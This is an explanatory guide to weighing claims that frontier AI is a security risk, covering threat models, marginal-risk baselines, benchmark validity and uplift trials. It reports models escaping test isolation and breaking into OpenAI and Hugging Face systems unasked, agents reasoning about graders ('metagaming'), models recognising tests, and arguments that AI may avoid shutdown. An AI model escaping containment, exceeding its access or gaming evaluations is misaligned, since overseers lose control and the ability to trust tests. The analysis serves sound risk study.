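# How to judge the case that frontier AI is a serious security risk, and why people disagree about it

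## What is claimed, who disputes it, and what a judge needs to know first

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models from a handful of companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. They can write and debug software, work through scientific literature and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Many of the people who build them, and some officials and academics, think these systems are a serious security risk. Others think the claim is exaggerated or premature, or suspect the companies of profiting from it. President Trump has called talk of risks to humanity a "hoax".

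The Federation of American Scientists, in *Converging Risks* (2026), warns that the frontier is hard to define because AI capabilities are uneven, hard to measure and dependent on context. A system may solve a difficult problem and then fail at one that looks easier to a person. In American government documents from late 2026, officials use "Super Intelligence", or "SI", for much the same systems as "frontier AI".

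### Three threats

In this dispute, "security risk" means the chance of severe harm to people, infrastructure or states by one of three routes. The first is a cyber attack, in which someone uses a model to find software flaws and break in, perhaps faster or against more targets than they could alone. The second is biological or chemical weapons, where the worry is that a model helps someone past a step that would otherwise have stopped them. The third needs no human wrongdoer, because the AI system itself does something that nobody with authority over it asked for or allowed.

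OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a case of this last kind. During internal tests of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately turned down, the company's models got around the controls that should have isolated them. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models used the methods of a cyber attack, so the categories overlap, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

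A threat model describes a path from an actor and a capability to a particular harm. For example, a small group with some training in biology uses a chatbot to get through a production step that defeated earlier groups, then releases the product in a city. A critic can question each step in that path. The claim that "AI could help terrorists" would need this kind of detail to be a threat model.

The Federation of American Scientists checks the links with a formula familiar from national security work: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities, vulnerability covers the weaknesses they can exploit, and consequence is the resulting harm. None of these has agreed units, so the formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation. Still, because the factors are multiplied, the risk is close to zero if any one of them is.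 Two people can therefore agree entirely about what a model can do while one of them sees little danger because she expects defenders to fix their software first.

### Where things stand in December 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own risk scale, the Preparedness Framework. "Critical" means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with no person guiding each step. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting flaws, which it also rates Critical. The company's own counts, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, are 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that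 Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them new. In late September Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Two months later Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if that harmed the company. On 2 December the NSA (the US National Security Agency) and two other federal agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries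 affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. As of early December, much of this evidence rests on the companies' own word or on people the public cannot identify.

### Three claims in one slogan

"Frontier AI is a serious security risk" sounds like a single statement. People who repeat it usually mean at least one of the following, often without saying which:

1. Present models add danger: severe harm is more likely today than it would be if these systems did not exist.
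2. Future models will add danger, by some date or at some level of ability, even if today's do not.
3. A given policy is therefore right: developers should pause, say, or governments should test models before release.

People can easily accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may think that current models are fairly harmless but that the trend is alarming. Someone else may accept that current models help hackers but expect progress to stall. A third person may believe both claims about danger and still think a pause would do more harm than good. Support for a policy doesn't always depend on a belief about danger, either. The Federation of American Scientists lists measures, such as better testing and more technical staff in government, that people with very different expectations of AI could all support for their own reasons.

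Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made all three claims in one blog post of 22 November, which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) summarises. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On a logarithmic version of the scale, tested on OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki's claim about the present is that "transformative capabilities" in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics have emerged below 0.8. OpenAI's forecast is that more will emerge between about 0.68 and 0.7. The policy he proposes is that developers commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they have better ways to understand and monitor what models do. A reader could accept every measurement and still reject the limits, perhaps because perplexity does not map directly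 onto tasks, as Pachocki concedes, or because a ceiling that one company proposes does not bind its rivals.

The best-known sceptical position has the same structure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) say their slogan is a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A judge therefore needs to ask both sides which kind of claim they are making, since the evidence differs for each. A hacking test from last month is direct evidence of what present models can do but only indirect evidence of what their successors will do, and no test can settle by itself whether the benefits of a pause outweigh its drawbacks.

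### Who disputes it, and from where

Critics of the warnings object to different things. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press story of September 2026, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agrees that there has been too much alarmism. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of existential risk pushes aside dangers that already exist, such as military systems that help to kill people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, fears that AI could speed the making of bioweapons or bring on nuclear war. Yet he distrusts the companies' warnings, which he thinks dissipate the political will to do something useful. Sorting speakers by whether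 they welcome those warnings is therefore not much help, because it would group Kokotajlo with Sacks.

The Federation of American Scientists instead groups people in this debate by what kind of technology they think AI is. It names three camps and acknowledges that many people hold views from more than one.

The "mirage" camp thinks AI is limited and will stay so. In its view, the only actors are people and institutions: the firms that sell AI, the investors who fund it, and the officials and commentators who fall for the hype. It compares AI today to cryptocurrencies and to AI's own past, when grand promises repeatedly led to disappointment and funding cuts. It fears a bubble, hasty deployment of systems that do not work, and governments so distracted by imagined futures that they neglect fraud, bad procurement and exploited workers. The strongest version of this view is harder to hold after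 2026, because AI has found dozens of browser flaws that the browser's own maker rates as serious. That finding does not refute the camp's economic argument, since a useful tool can still attract far too much money.

The "normal technology" camp also treats humans as the main actors, but it usually looks at a person or an organisation working with AI, such as a firm, ministry or army that reorganises itself around the new tool. Its precedents are steam and electricity. Electricity mattered enormously, but it raised productivity only after factory owners rearranged their factories, and this camp expects AI's effects to take decades for similar reasons. It worries that systems will do well in a pilot and fail in practice, that people will trust them too much, and that some states or firms will adopt them much faster than others. It also worries about capability spreading to less skilled attackers,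 so a member of this camp can accept a good deal of the case about cyber attack and biological weapons.

The "autonomous power" camp holds that AI systems may become actors in their own right. Proponents point to the pace of progress, especially in software, and to the prospect of AI speeding up AI research. They also argue, more abstractly, that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it succeed. They draw comparisons with biological evolution, unfamiliar forms of intelligence and pandemics. Their main fear is that people will lose control of systems far more capable than they are, possibly ending in extinction. They fear the concentration of power almost as much.

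Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chairs an international scientific report on AI safety, set out the case in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* in July 2024. He argues that nobody currently knows how to make an AI at or above human level behave as its developers intend. He separates this problem from stopping people who would abuse such a system, and notes that if humanity could coordinate perfectly, it could decline to run the dangerous experiments.

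The camps can read the same event very differently, as the Hugging Face break-in shows. Someone from the mirage camp would probably see a company that lowered its safeguards and built a poor enclosure. A believer in normal technology might see a failure of the whole arrangement of engineers, monitors and software, a kind of failure that accident investigators know well. Someone from the autonomous-power camp would be struck that the models went where nobody had sent them. The facts in OpenAI's account are compatible with all three readings. The camps diverge this early in large part because they disagree about whether AI can count as an actor.

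The scheme warrants some caution. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for the work. The Federation of American Scientists examines global risk largely through the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views, and uses "mirage" mainly as a warning against hype. That choice seems defensible, but it gives the least space to the sceptics who doubt the most.

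### Distinctions that the rest depends on

A premise is a statement that an argument's conclusion is supposed to follow from. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are, but a valid argument can have false premises. For example, someone might argue that GPT-6 Astra can break into many well-protected systems, that criminals will get unrestricted use of it, and that severe harm follows whenever criminals get unrestricted use of such a model. They would conclude that severe harm will follow. This argument is valid, but whether to believe its conclusion depends largely on the premise about unrestricted use, and OpenAI says it requires stronger safeguards for Astra because of the model's rating.

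The opposite mistake, concluding too much from a demonstration, is just as common. Even if GPT-6 Cyber did find 81 serious flaws in Firefox, attackers are not necessarily ahead now, because Mozilla has begun to release fixes and the browser may end up safer than before. Bengio complains that many arguments for not worrying are intuitions with no chain of reasoning behind them. His complaint is often fair, and it applies equally to worried people who see an impressive demonstration and immediately conclude that catastrophe will follow.

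The second distinction is between an argument and the person who makes it. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the investment-data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the leading AI companies are building "a wall or a moat" against competitors and using safety as the reason, shortly before they sell shares to the public. He may well be right, but nobody's motives change how many flaws the Linux kernel has or what a model can do. Motives do matter when the evidence is someone's testimony. If the public has only OpenAI's word for the 948 exploits, then OpenAI's interest in looking powerful is a good reason to want a second source, such as the Linux maintainers to whom it has sent 304 critical findings. Companies can also have a financial interest in playing down the risk. Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown, and Bengio accuses the lobbies that favour acceleration of protecting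 their profits.

People also move from a factual claim to a recommendation without noticing. The encryption news of December 2026 is good practice for telling the two apart. In a joint statement, the NSA, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency judged that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question, and in the same paragraph urged government and industry to upgrade fast. The NSA used stronger words in its own release, calling the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Both descriptions can be true, because the joint statement concerns the present and the NSA's release also considers future quantum computers.

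Outside specialists took a similar view. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly to new algorithms. These positions are also consistent, because adversaries are already storing encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, and replacing cryptography can be slow and expensive. Waiting for proof of a break could mean acting too late, so the recommendation can be right even if AI has not cracked encryption.

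Conversely, someone could believe all of the companies' warnings and still reject the remedy they propose. Conrad Stosz, who once led the US government's centre for testing AI models, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times story that the companies are not asking for more oversight from that centre. They propose to set their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators.

### The questions, in order

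Anyone who has to judge the dispute can take it in this order:

1. What exactly is the argument, step by step, and where is it weakest?
2. How well do test scores, experiments and real incidents support each step?
3. How does this go in a live quarrel, such as the one in 2026 over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model?
4. When does a probability help, and when does it only look precise?
5. How much should a developer's warning about its own product count?
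6. Which question, if somebody answered it, would change the minds of people on either side?
7. Who has to prove what? If Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for slower development, does a critic owe him an alternative?
8. How can opponents arrange a debate so that their arguments meet?
9. What does the evidence then support, and what stays open?

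## Writing the argument out so that each step can be tested

The warning "This model will let unskilled criminals disable a hospital network" names an actor, a capability and a harm, which makes it more specific than most. But nobody could test it as it stands, because it combines several claims that each need a different kind of investigation. A security engineer can test whether the model can break into a typical hospital system, but she can't learn from those tests whether criminals will get hold of the model, or whether they could have done the same damage with tools they already had.

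The first step is to word the conclusion so that people could later agree on whether it came true. The next is to list the speaker's reasons and look for ways they could all be true and the conclusion still be false. If the only reason is that the model broke into a test network in a demonstration, the conclusion could still be false because safeguards keep criminals from using the model, because real hospitals have better defences than the test network, or because nobody tries. For each of these possibilities, the argument needs a premise that rules it out.

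The conclusion of the hospital warning might be that within two years unskilled criminals will disable a hospital network that they could not have disabled without this model. This conclusion follows from the seven premises below. The demonstration supports only premise 6, and the speaker has left the other six unstated.

| Premise | Kind | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "Unskilled" means never having broken into a network before. "Disable" means that staff lose access to patient records for at least a day. | Definition | Nothing, though people can reject it as too loose or too strict |
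| 2. Some unskilled criminals would like to attack a hospital, for money or out of malice. | Fact | Police records and criminal forums that show no such interest |
| 3. Some of them will get the model to help, despite its safeguards. | Forecast | Two years in which nobody of this kind gets past the safeguards |
| 4. Within two years, some of those who get help will go through with an attack. | Forecast | Two years without an attempt |
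| 5. Some of the hospitals they choose will still have weak defences. | Forecast | Inspections which show that hospitals have closed the usual gaps |
| 6. With the model's help, an unskilled person can complete every stage of an attack on such a hospital, often enough that some attempts succeed. | Causal claim | A controlled trial in which novices with the model keep failing at some stage |
| 7. Without this model, the same people would have failed. | Causal claim | A trial in which novices with older tools or a rival model do just as well |

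The labels matter because they show what sort of support each step needs. Anyone with access to the records can settle a question of fact. Until a forecast's date passes, it can be judged only from trends and past cases. A causal claim needs a comparison between people who have the model and people who don't. A definition can't be false, but it affects how significant the conclusion is. For example, the warning would be true but trivial if "disable" included slowing down a website.

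The table has no value premise because the warning doesn't yet recommend anything. If someone adds "so the company must not release it", the argument needs at least two more premises. Premise 8 is the causal claim that withholding the model would prevent such attacks, which is false if the criminals would switch to another model. Premise 9 is the value judgement that preventing the attacks matters more than whatever people lose by not having the model. Evidence can inform premise 9, for instance by showing how many flaws hospitals would have found and fixed with the model's help, but two people who agree on every figure can still disagree about which matters more.

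The argument works only if all its premises are true, so its conclusion can be unlikely even when each step is plausible. A critic needs to refute only one premise, but should say which one. Refuting a premise doesn't always defeat the warning, though. If some of the criminals could have carried out their attacks with older tools, the speaker can still make the weaker claim that the model will increase the number of successful attacks, which may be serious enough.

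Research from 2025 gives the word "unskilled" less support than one might expect. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimated the total risk in nine attack scenarios, both without AI and with the best AI systems of the time. The estimate was higher with AI in seven of them, but AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and they are based on systems that are now old. A model with GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating could supply the skill that the criminal lacks, which makes premise 6 much easier to believe. For the strongest models, the argument's weak points are now more likely to be premises 3 and 5, which concern access and defences.

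### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The security formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, is a good way to look for premises missing from the list. In the hospital case, premises 2, 3, 4 and 6 cover threat, which includes the criminals, their motives and what the model enables them to do. Only premise 5 covers vulnerability, which includes unpatched software and also institutional weaknesses, such as a night shift with nobody who can isolate an infected machine.

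The table contains little about consequences. Losing patient records for a day is bad, but whether anyone is harmed depends on whether the wards can work on paper, whether ambulances can go elsewhere, and how far the damage spreads. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of NotPetya, malware that spread automatically between connected systems in 2017 and caused disruption far beyond its original target. Calling the hospital threat "severe" therefore requires a further premise about injuries or spread.

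The factors can also help us decide where to intervene. Vaccination greatly lowered the risk from polio by making people much less vulnerable to it, although the virus still exists. Similarly, a hospital with tested backups has less to lose from an attack, whatever tools the attackers use.

Because the formula is a multiplication, people are tempted to put in numbers. But the factors have no agreed units, and the Federation points out that they are also not independent, because attackers adapt to defences. In an invented example that shows how much this can matter, criminals can tell which of two hospitals is well defended and which is not. They never attack the strong one and have a 20% chance of attacking the weak one in a given year. An attack would succeed 10% of the time at the strong hospital and 90% at the weak one.

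The average threat is then 10% and the average vulnerability 50%, which multiply to a 5% chance of a successful attack per hospital. The true average is 9%, because the weak hospital's chance is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% and the strong hospital's is zero. Multiplying the averages misses nearly half the risk. More precise averages would not help, because the error comes from assuming that the attackers' choice of hospital is unrelated to its defences.

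### What the model adds

Premise 7 concerns marginal risk, the risk a system adds beyond what people could already do without it. The usual framework for examining it comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), who set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. (Kapoor also co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.) They had in mind open models, whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, anyone can download. The six steps apply just as well to the hospital case:

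1. Identify the threat. An unskilled gang after a ransom will use different methods from a state that wants chaos.
2. Establish the existing risk, meaning how often such gangs already disable hospitals without the model.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as email filters, backups and the police.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. What can the gang do with this model that it couldn't do with a search engine, ready-made attack software or some other model?
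5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk, perhaps by using the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They judged that none of the six was enough on its own to show an added risk, but did not conclude that the six were wrong. In one of their examples, a language model can produce accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can a web search. Researchers can therefore disagree about whether the same output is alarming, depending on whether they take step 2.

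In February 2024, they analysed software that finds security flaws and concluded that open models added little risk. Attackers had long had "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. The group knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models, and defenders could use the models too. Under step 6, they recorded their assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. That assumption needs fresh evidence after the discoveries in Firefox. Because they wrote it down, a reader in 2026 can much more easily tell which part of the 2024 conclusion to recheck.

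The framework can also support concern about a risk. When the same group applied it to sexual images made of people without their consent, they found considerable added risk and few plausible defences.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that this approach offers no way to weigh a model's benefits against its added risk, and that it covers only known kinds of harm. It also fits some threats better than others. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the frequency of past incidents to estimate the risk without language models, then adds their effect. It notes that no such baseline exists for AI systems that escape human control. If a model broke into a hospital with no human attacker behind it, the entire risk would be new.

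### Added to what?

Every estimate of added risk depends on a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several in current use: human performance, the world at some earlier date, the developer's previous model and a competitor's model. It found that at least six of thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred, openly or by implication, to competitors' models. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

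OpenAI's April 2025 clause lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would also have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. According to Fortune (2025), the company had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

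Meta's rule of February 2025 was harder to trigger, because a model reached the "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two models could each help criminals disable a hospital, the rule, read literally, might cover neither, because criminals who lost one would use the other. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. If a worker gets cancer after working in five asbestos mines, and exposure in any two would have been enough, avoiding any one mine would not have prevented the cancer. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each company liable.

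Governments use comparisons too. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested an upgraded Claude model against its predecessor. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies use open models as a reference point for security measures, though Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether they can do so for safety measures. There is a precedent in European transport, where a new system must bring no more risk than the existing state of the art (*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, 2026). But an aviation regulator would probably not relax its safety rules for an airline because a competitor had more passenger deaths.

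Critics say that comparing each release with the last lets total risk climb without anyone noticing. Suppose criminals disable ten hospital networks a year, and each new model raises that yearly total by one. The first model raises it from 10 to 11, or 10%, and the tenth raises it from 19 to 20, or about 5%. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, even though the ten models together have doubled the total. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope. It also objects to using every available model as the baseline, since some widely available models already lack adequate safeguards.

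The forum post *marginal risk is bs* puts the objection more bluntly, calling marginal risk an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It asks readers to imagine a careless laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Few people would excuse that laboratory just because others were doing similar work. Commenters replied that people who build AI don't justify themselves this way, since they believe they are improving the odds of a good future. One also argued that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's added risk should be at least a tenth of the total.

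The answer to that last point was to imagine three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 99.2%. Without any one of them, it is still 96%, so each can say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points to the risk. The numbers are deliberately extreme, but the logic is right. The more reckless the other developers are, the less any one of them appears to contribute.

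Even the claim that one more unguarded model adds little may be false. Williams and colleagues point out that, for misuse, the claim holds only if bad actors already know about the competitor's risky model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using two models together. The claim is even less plausible for accidents, because more people are exposed when poorly protected models have more users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that comparing models on release day can't show how much harm an open model will do, since people can later modify it in ways that weaken its protections.

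Total risk is often impossible to measure, which gives defenders of marginal risk a good practical reply. Catastrophes are rare and there is little data on them, whereas a tester could soon compare two groups of novices. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a related argument in *MARIA*, that it may still be possible to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when nobody can establish the right answers.

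A better reply to the boiling frog problem is to use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers were inconsistent about whether they used a pre-AI or post-AI baseline, and recommended that they state which. In the hospital example, a comparison with the world before the first model would show all ten added attacks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a similar approach for one threat, which is that a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Its baseline there is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

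The same policy now gives priority to the risk from the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says its previous policy aimed to keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, whatever others did. But the May 2025 version that Williams and colleagues quote already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival failed to match them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports assess both overall and marginal risk, which is a partial safeguard against risk that rises gradually.

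Reporting both comparisons seems right. A company can use the comparison with the latest rival to judge what would change if it withheld this model, and a government can use the comparison with 2023 to judge how much worse AI has made things. A small difference from the latest rival is not reassuring if the difference from 2023 is large, and that combination may mean that only a rule binding on every developer would help.

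### Five questions as a check

The Federation of American Scientists offers policymakers five questions for bringing out the assumptions in a proposal. Applied to the proposal that a company should keep the hospital-attacking model from the public, they run like this:

1. Who or what is the relevant actor: people, people working with AI, or AI itself? Here it is criminals with a model. Checking customers' identities might stop them, but it would not stop a model that attacked a hospital during an internal test.
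2. Which arguments, evidence and historical comparisons does the proposal rely on? A person who thinks of NotPetya will expect an attack to spread. Someone who thinks of fuzzing tools, which defenders adopted too, will expect hospitals to catch up.
3. What kind of risk or opportunity does it focus on? This proposal is about deliberate misuse, so it overlooks hospitals that could use the model to find their own flaws.
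4. What evidence would support or challenge it? The right-hand column of the table gives the answers for the warning, but premises 8 and 9 need answers as well.
5. Will that evidence arrive in time to change course, and can anyone speed it up? A trial with novices might take months. If the company has published the weights by then, it can't take them back.

### Common faults

"Will let" in the hospital warning means only that criminals will be able to attack, but many listeners hear a prediction that they will. Getting from the first claim to the second requires premises 3, 4 and 5. Even the first claim may be too strong if the model succeeds only now and then. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* notes that developers may overestimate a risk if they ignore the obstacles in society, and underestimate it if they ignore what attackers stand to gain. For example,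 a gang that expects a large ransom has good reason to keep trying after a failure.

"Dangerous" often changes its meaning during an argument. An engineer may call a model dangerous because it broke into a test network. A journalist repeats the word to mean that attacks are likely, and a politician takes it to mean that the model should be illegal. Critics do the same with "safe" when they call a model safe because it hasn't hurt anyone yet. A writer can avoid this by replacing the word each time with the claim it stands for. If the conclusion no longer follows, the argument is missing a premise, and the shift in meaning had hidden the gap.

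Some claims also make a comparison but leave out one side. "The model makes attacks easier" is incomplete until the speaker says easier than what, and for whom. A percentage can also leave out the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

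Perhaps the most tempting mistake is to go straight from a capability to a policy. The companies' own rules can encourage this. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that many developers' safety frameworks did not explicitly link capabilities to their possible real-world effects. A test result can show that the model breaks into hospital systems, but the case for withholding the model also needs premises 8 and 9. Someone who accepts all seven premises of the warning could still decide that paying for hospital backups would prevent more harm than restricting one model, especially if criminals could switch to a rival company's.

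## Judging the evidence, from test scores to real incidents

Premise 6 of the hospital warning was that an unskilled person can complete every stage of an attack with the model's help. Someone defending it might cite the model's scores on a security exam, a test in which the model broke into a network by itself, a trial with real novices, a report of criminals using the model, or the damage from past attacks. These kinds of evidence differ in how much of the path from model to harm they cover. An exam covers only the beginning, while the record of past damage covers the whole path but mostly dates from before the models existed.

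### Knowledge tests

Knowledge tests measure how many questions a model answers correctly. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on this test, even within their own specialities. Such a result makes it hard to argue that the models lack the knowledge, but it doesn't show whether they can pass it on to someone with no laboratory experience.

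This is a problem of construct validity, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring what Matters* as the degree to which a test score is evidence for claims about what the test is supposed to measure. They divide a benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric. In the virology case, the phenomenon might be "ability to help someone produce a virus". The task is to pick out the true statements from a list, and the metric is the share of questions the model gets right. A model could get every question right and still be poor at guiding a beginner in a laboratory.

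Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 conference papers and had 29 experts review the 445 benchmarks that qualified. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Barely half of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure (construct validity). The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, up to 2024, so it can't show that any particular test of dangerous knowledge is bad, but it does give good reason to ask for evidence that such a test is valid.

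One way to get that evidence is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that a capability can't be measured directly, the way height can, and so looks for two patterns in models' scores. Scores on several tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and they should be less closely tied to scores on tests of other abilities. If models' virology scores always rose and fell with their history scores, the virology test would probably be measuring a general skill at taking tests.

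Knowledge tests overstate danger when the questions were in the model's training data, or when they happen to suit it. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. In biology, experts usually write the questions in technical language that a novice wouldn't know how to use.

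The tests can also make a model look less dangerous than it is. Most allow one answer per question, but a real user could talk to several models for hours. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues scored a model's refusal to answer as zero. That makes sense for measuring what an ordinary user would get, but someone who sees only the score could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

### Tests in which the model does the work

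Task and agent evaluations test something closer to the harm than exam questions do. The tester gives a model some tools and a goal, such as getting a hidden piece of text out of a protected program, and sees whether it succeeds. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview in this way. One genuine success shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, which exam answers can't show. But the test network may be easier to break into than a real hospital's, especially if nobody is monitoring it. The test may also understate the model's ability if the tester gives it less time or worse tools than a determined attacker would.

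How often the model succeeds also matters. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure reliability separately from capability. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One set involved web research and handling files, and the other simulated an airline's customer service. Each model attempted each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made the tools fail at random and had the models rate their own confidence.

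They score a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the model solves the task. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because both are perfectly predictable. A model that succeeds in three runs out of five scores only 0.04.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy improved a good deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The newer models were better at predicting whether they would succeed and broke fewer rules, though they were still inconsistent from one run to the next. Kapoor and Narayanan both worked on the study, and its result fits their "normal technology" view. The study used two benchmarks of fairly ordinary work and didn't test hacking or any of the strongest models of late 2026. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in one benchmark. Those tasks had understated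 the models' accuracy, which rose significantly when Rabanser and colleagues left them out.

A model's unreliability is reassuring in some security cases but not in others. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a system on each independent try. A company that needed ten successes in a row would have about a one in ten million chance of getting them, too low for the model to be useful. An attacker who needs only one success in ten tries has an 89% chance. If the attack instead has ten stages and the model completes each with 90% probability, a single attempt has about a 35% chance of success. Unreliability is therefore a strong argument against the risk when attempts are expensive or likely to alert someone, but a weak one when an attacker can retry cheaply. It offers no reassurance about AI systems that act without authorization, because in that case the unpredictable behaviour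 is the danger.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. If it then behaves better than it would elsewhere, the test understates the danger. The test can also overstate the danger, because a model that thinks its target is a dummy may attack more freely than it otherwise would. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents, meaning models working on their own with tools, that reasoned about how the grading program would judge them, which OpenAI calls "metagaming". The agents had misunderstood the grader, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

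That is evidence that models can think about a test and act on what they think, but it doesn't show that they behaved well during the test and badly afterwards. Awareness of testing weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones, because a model might hide a dangerous skill or a bad habit during a test but can't fake a break-in that the tester has verified.

### A trial with novices

In an uplift trial, researchers give one group of people a model and another group only ordinary tools, then compare how well the groups do. They assign people at random because keener or cleverer people might otherwise choose the model. The trial bears on both premises 6 and 7, since the second group shows what people can do without the model.

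*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial in a biology laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, four hours a day, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. All of them had the internet, but 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The five tasks were a proxy for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success in the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

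Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

However, the group with models did better in four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without models, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 steps, more people with models than without had completed the step in 21 cases.

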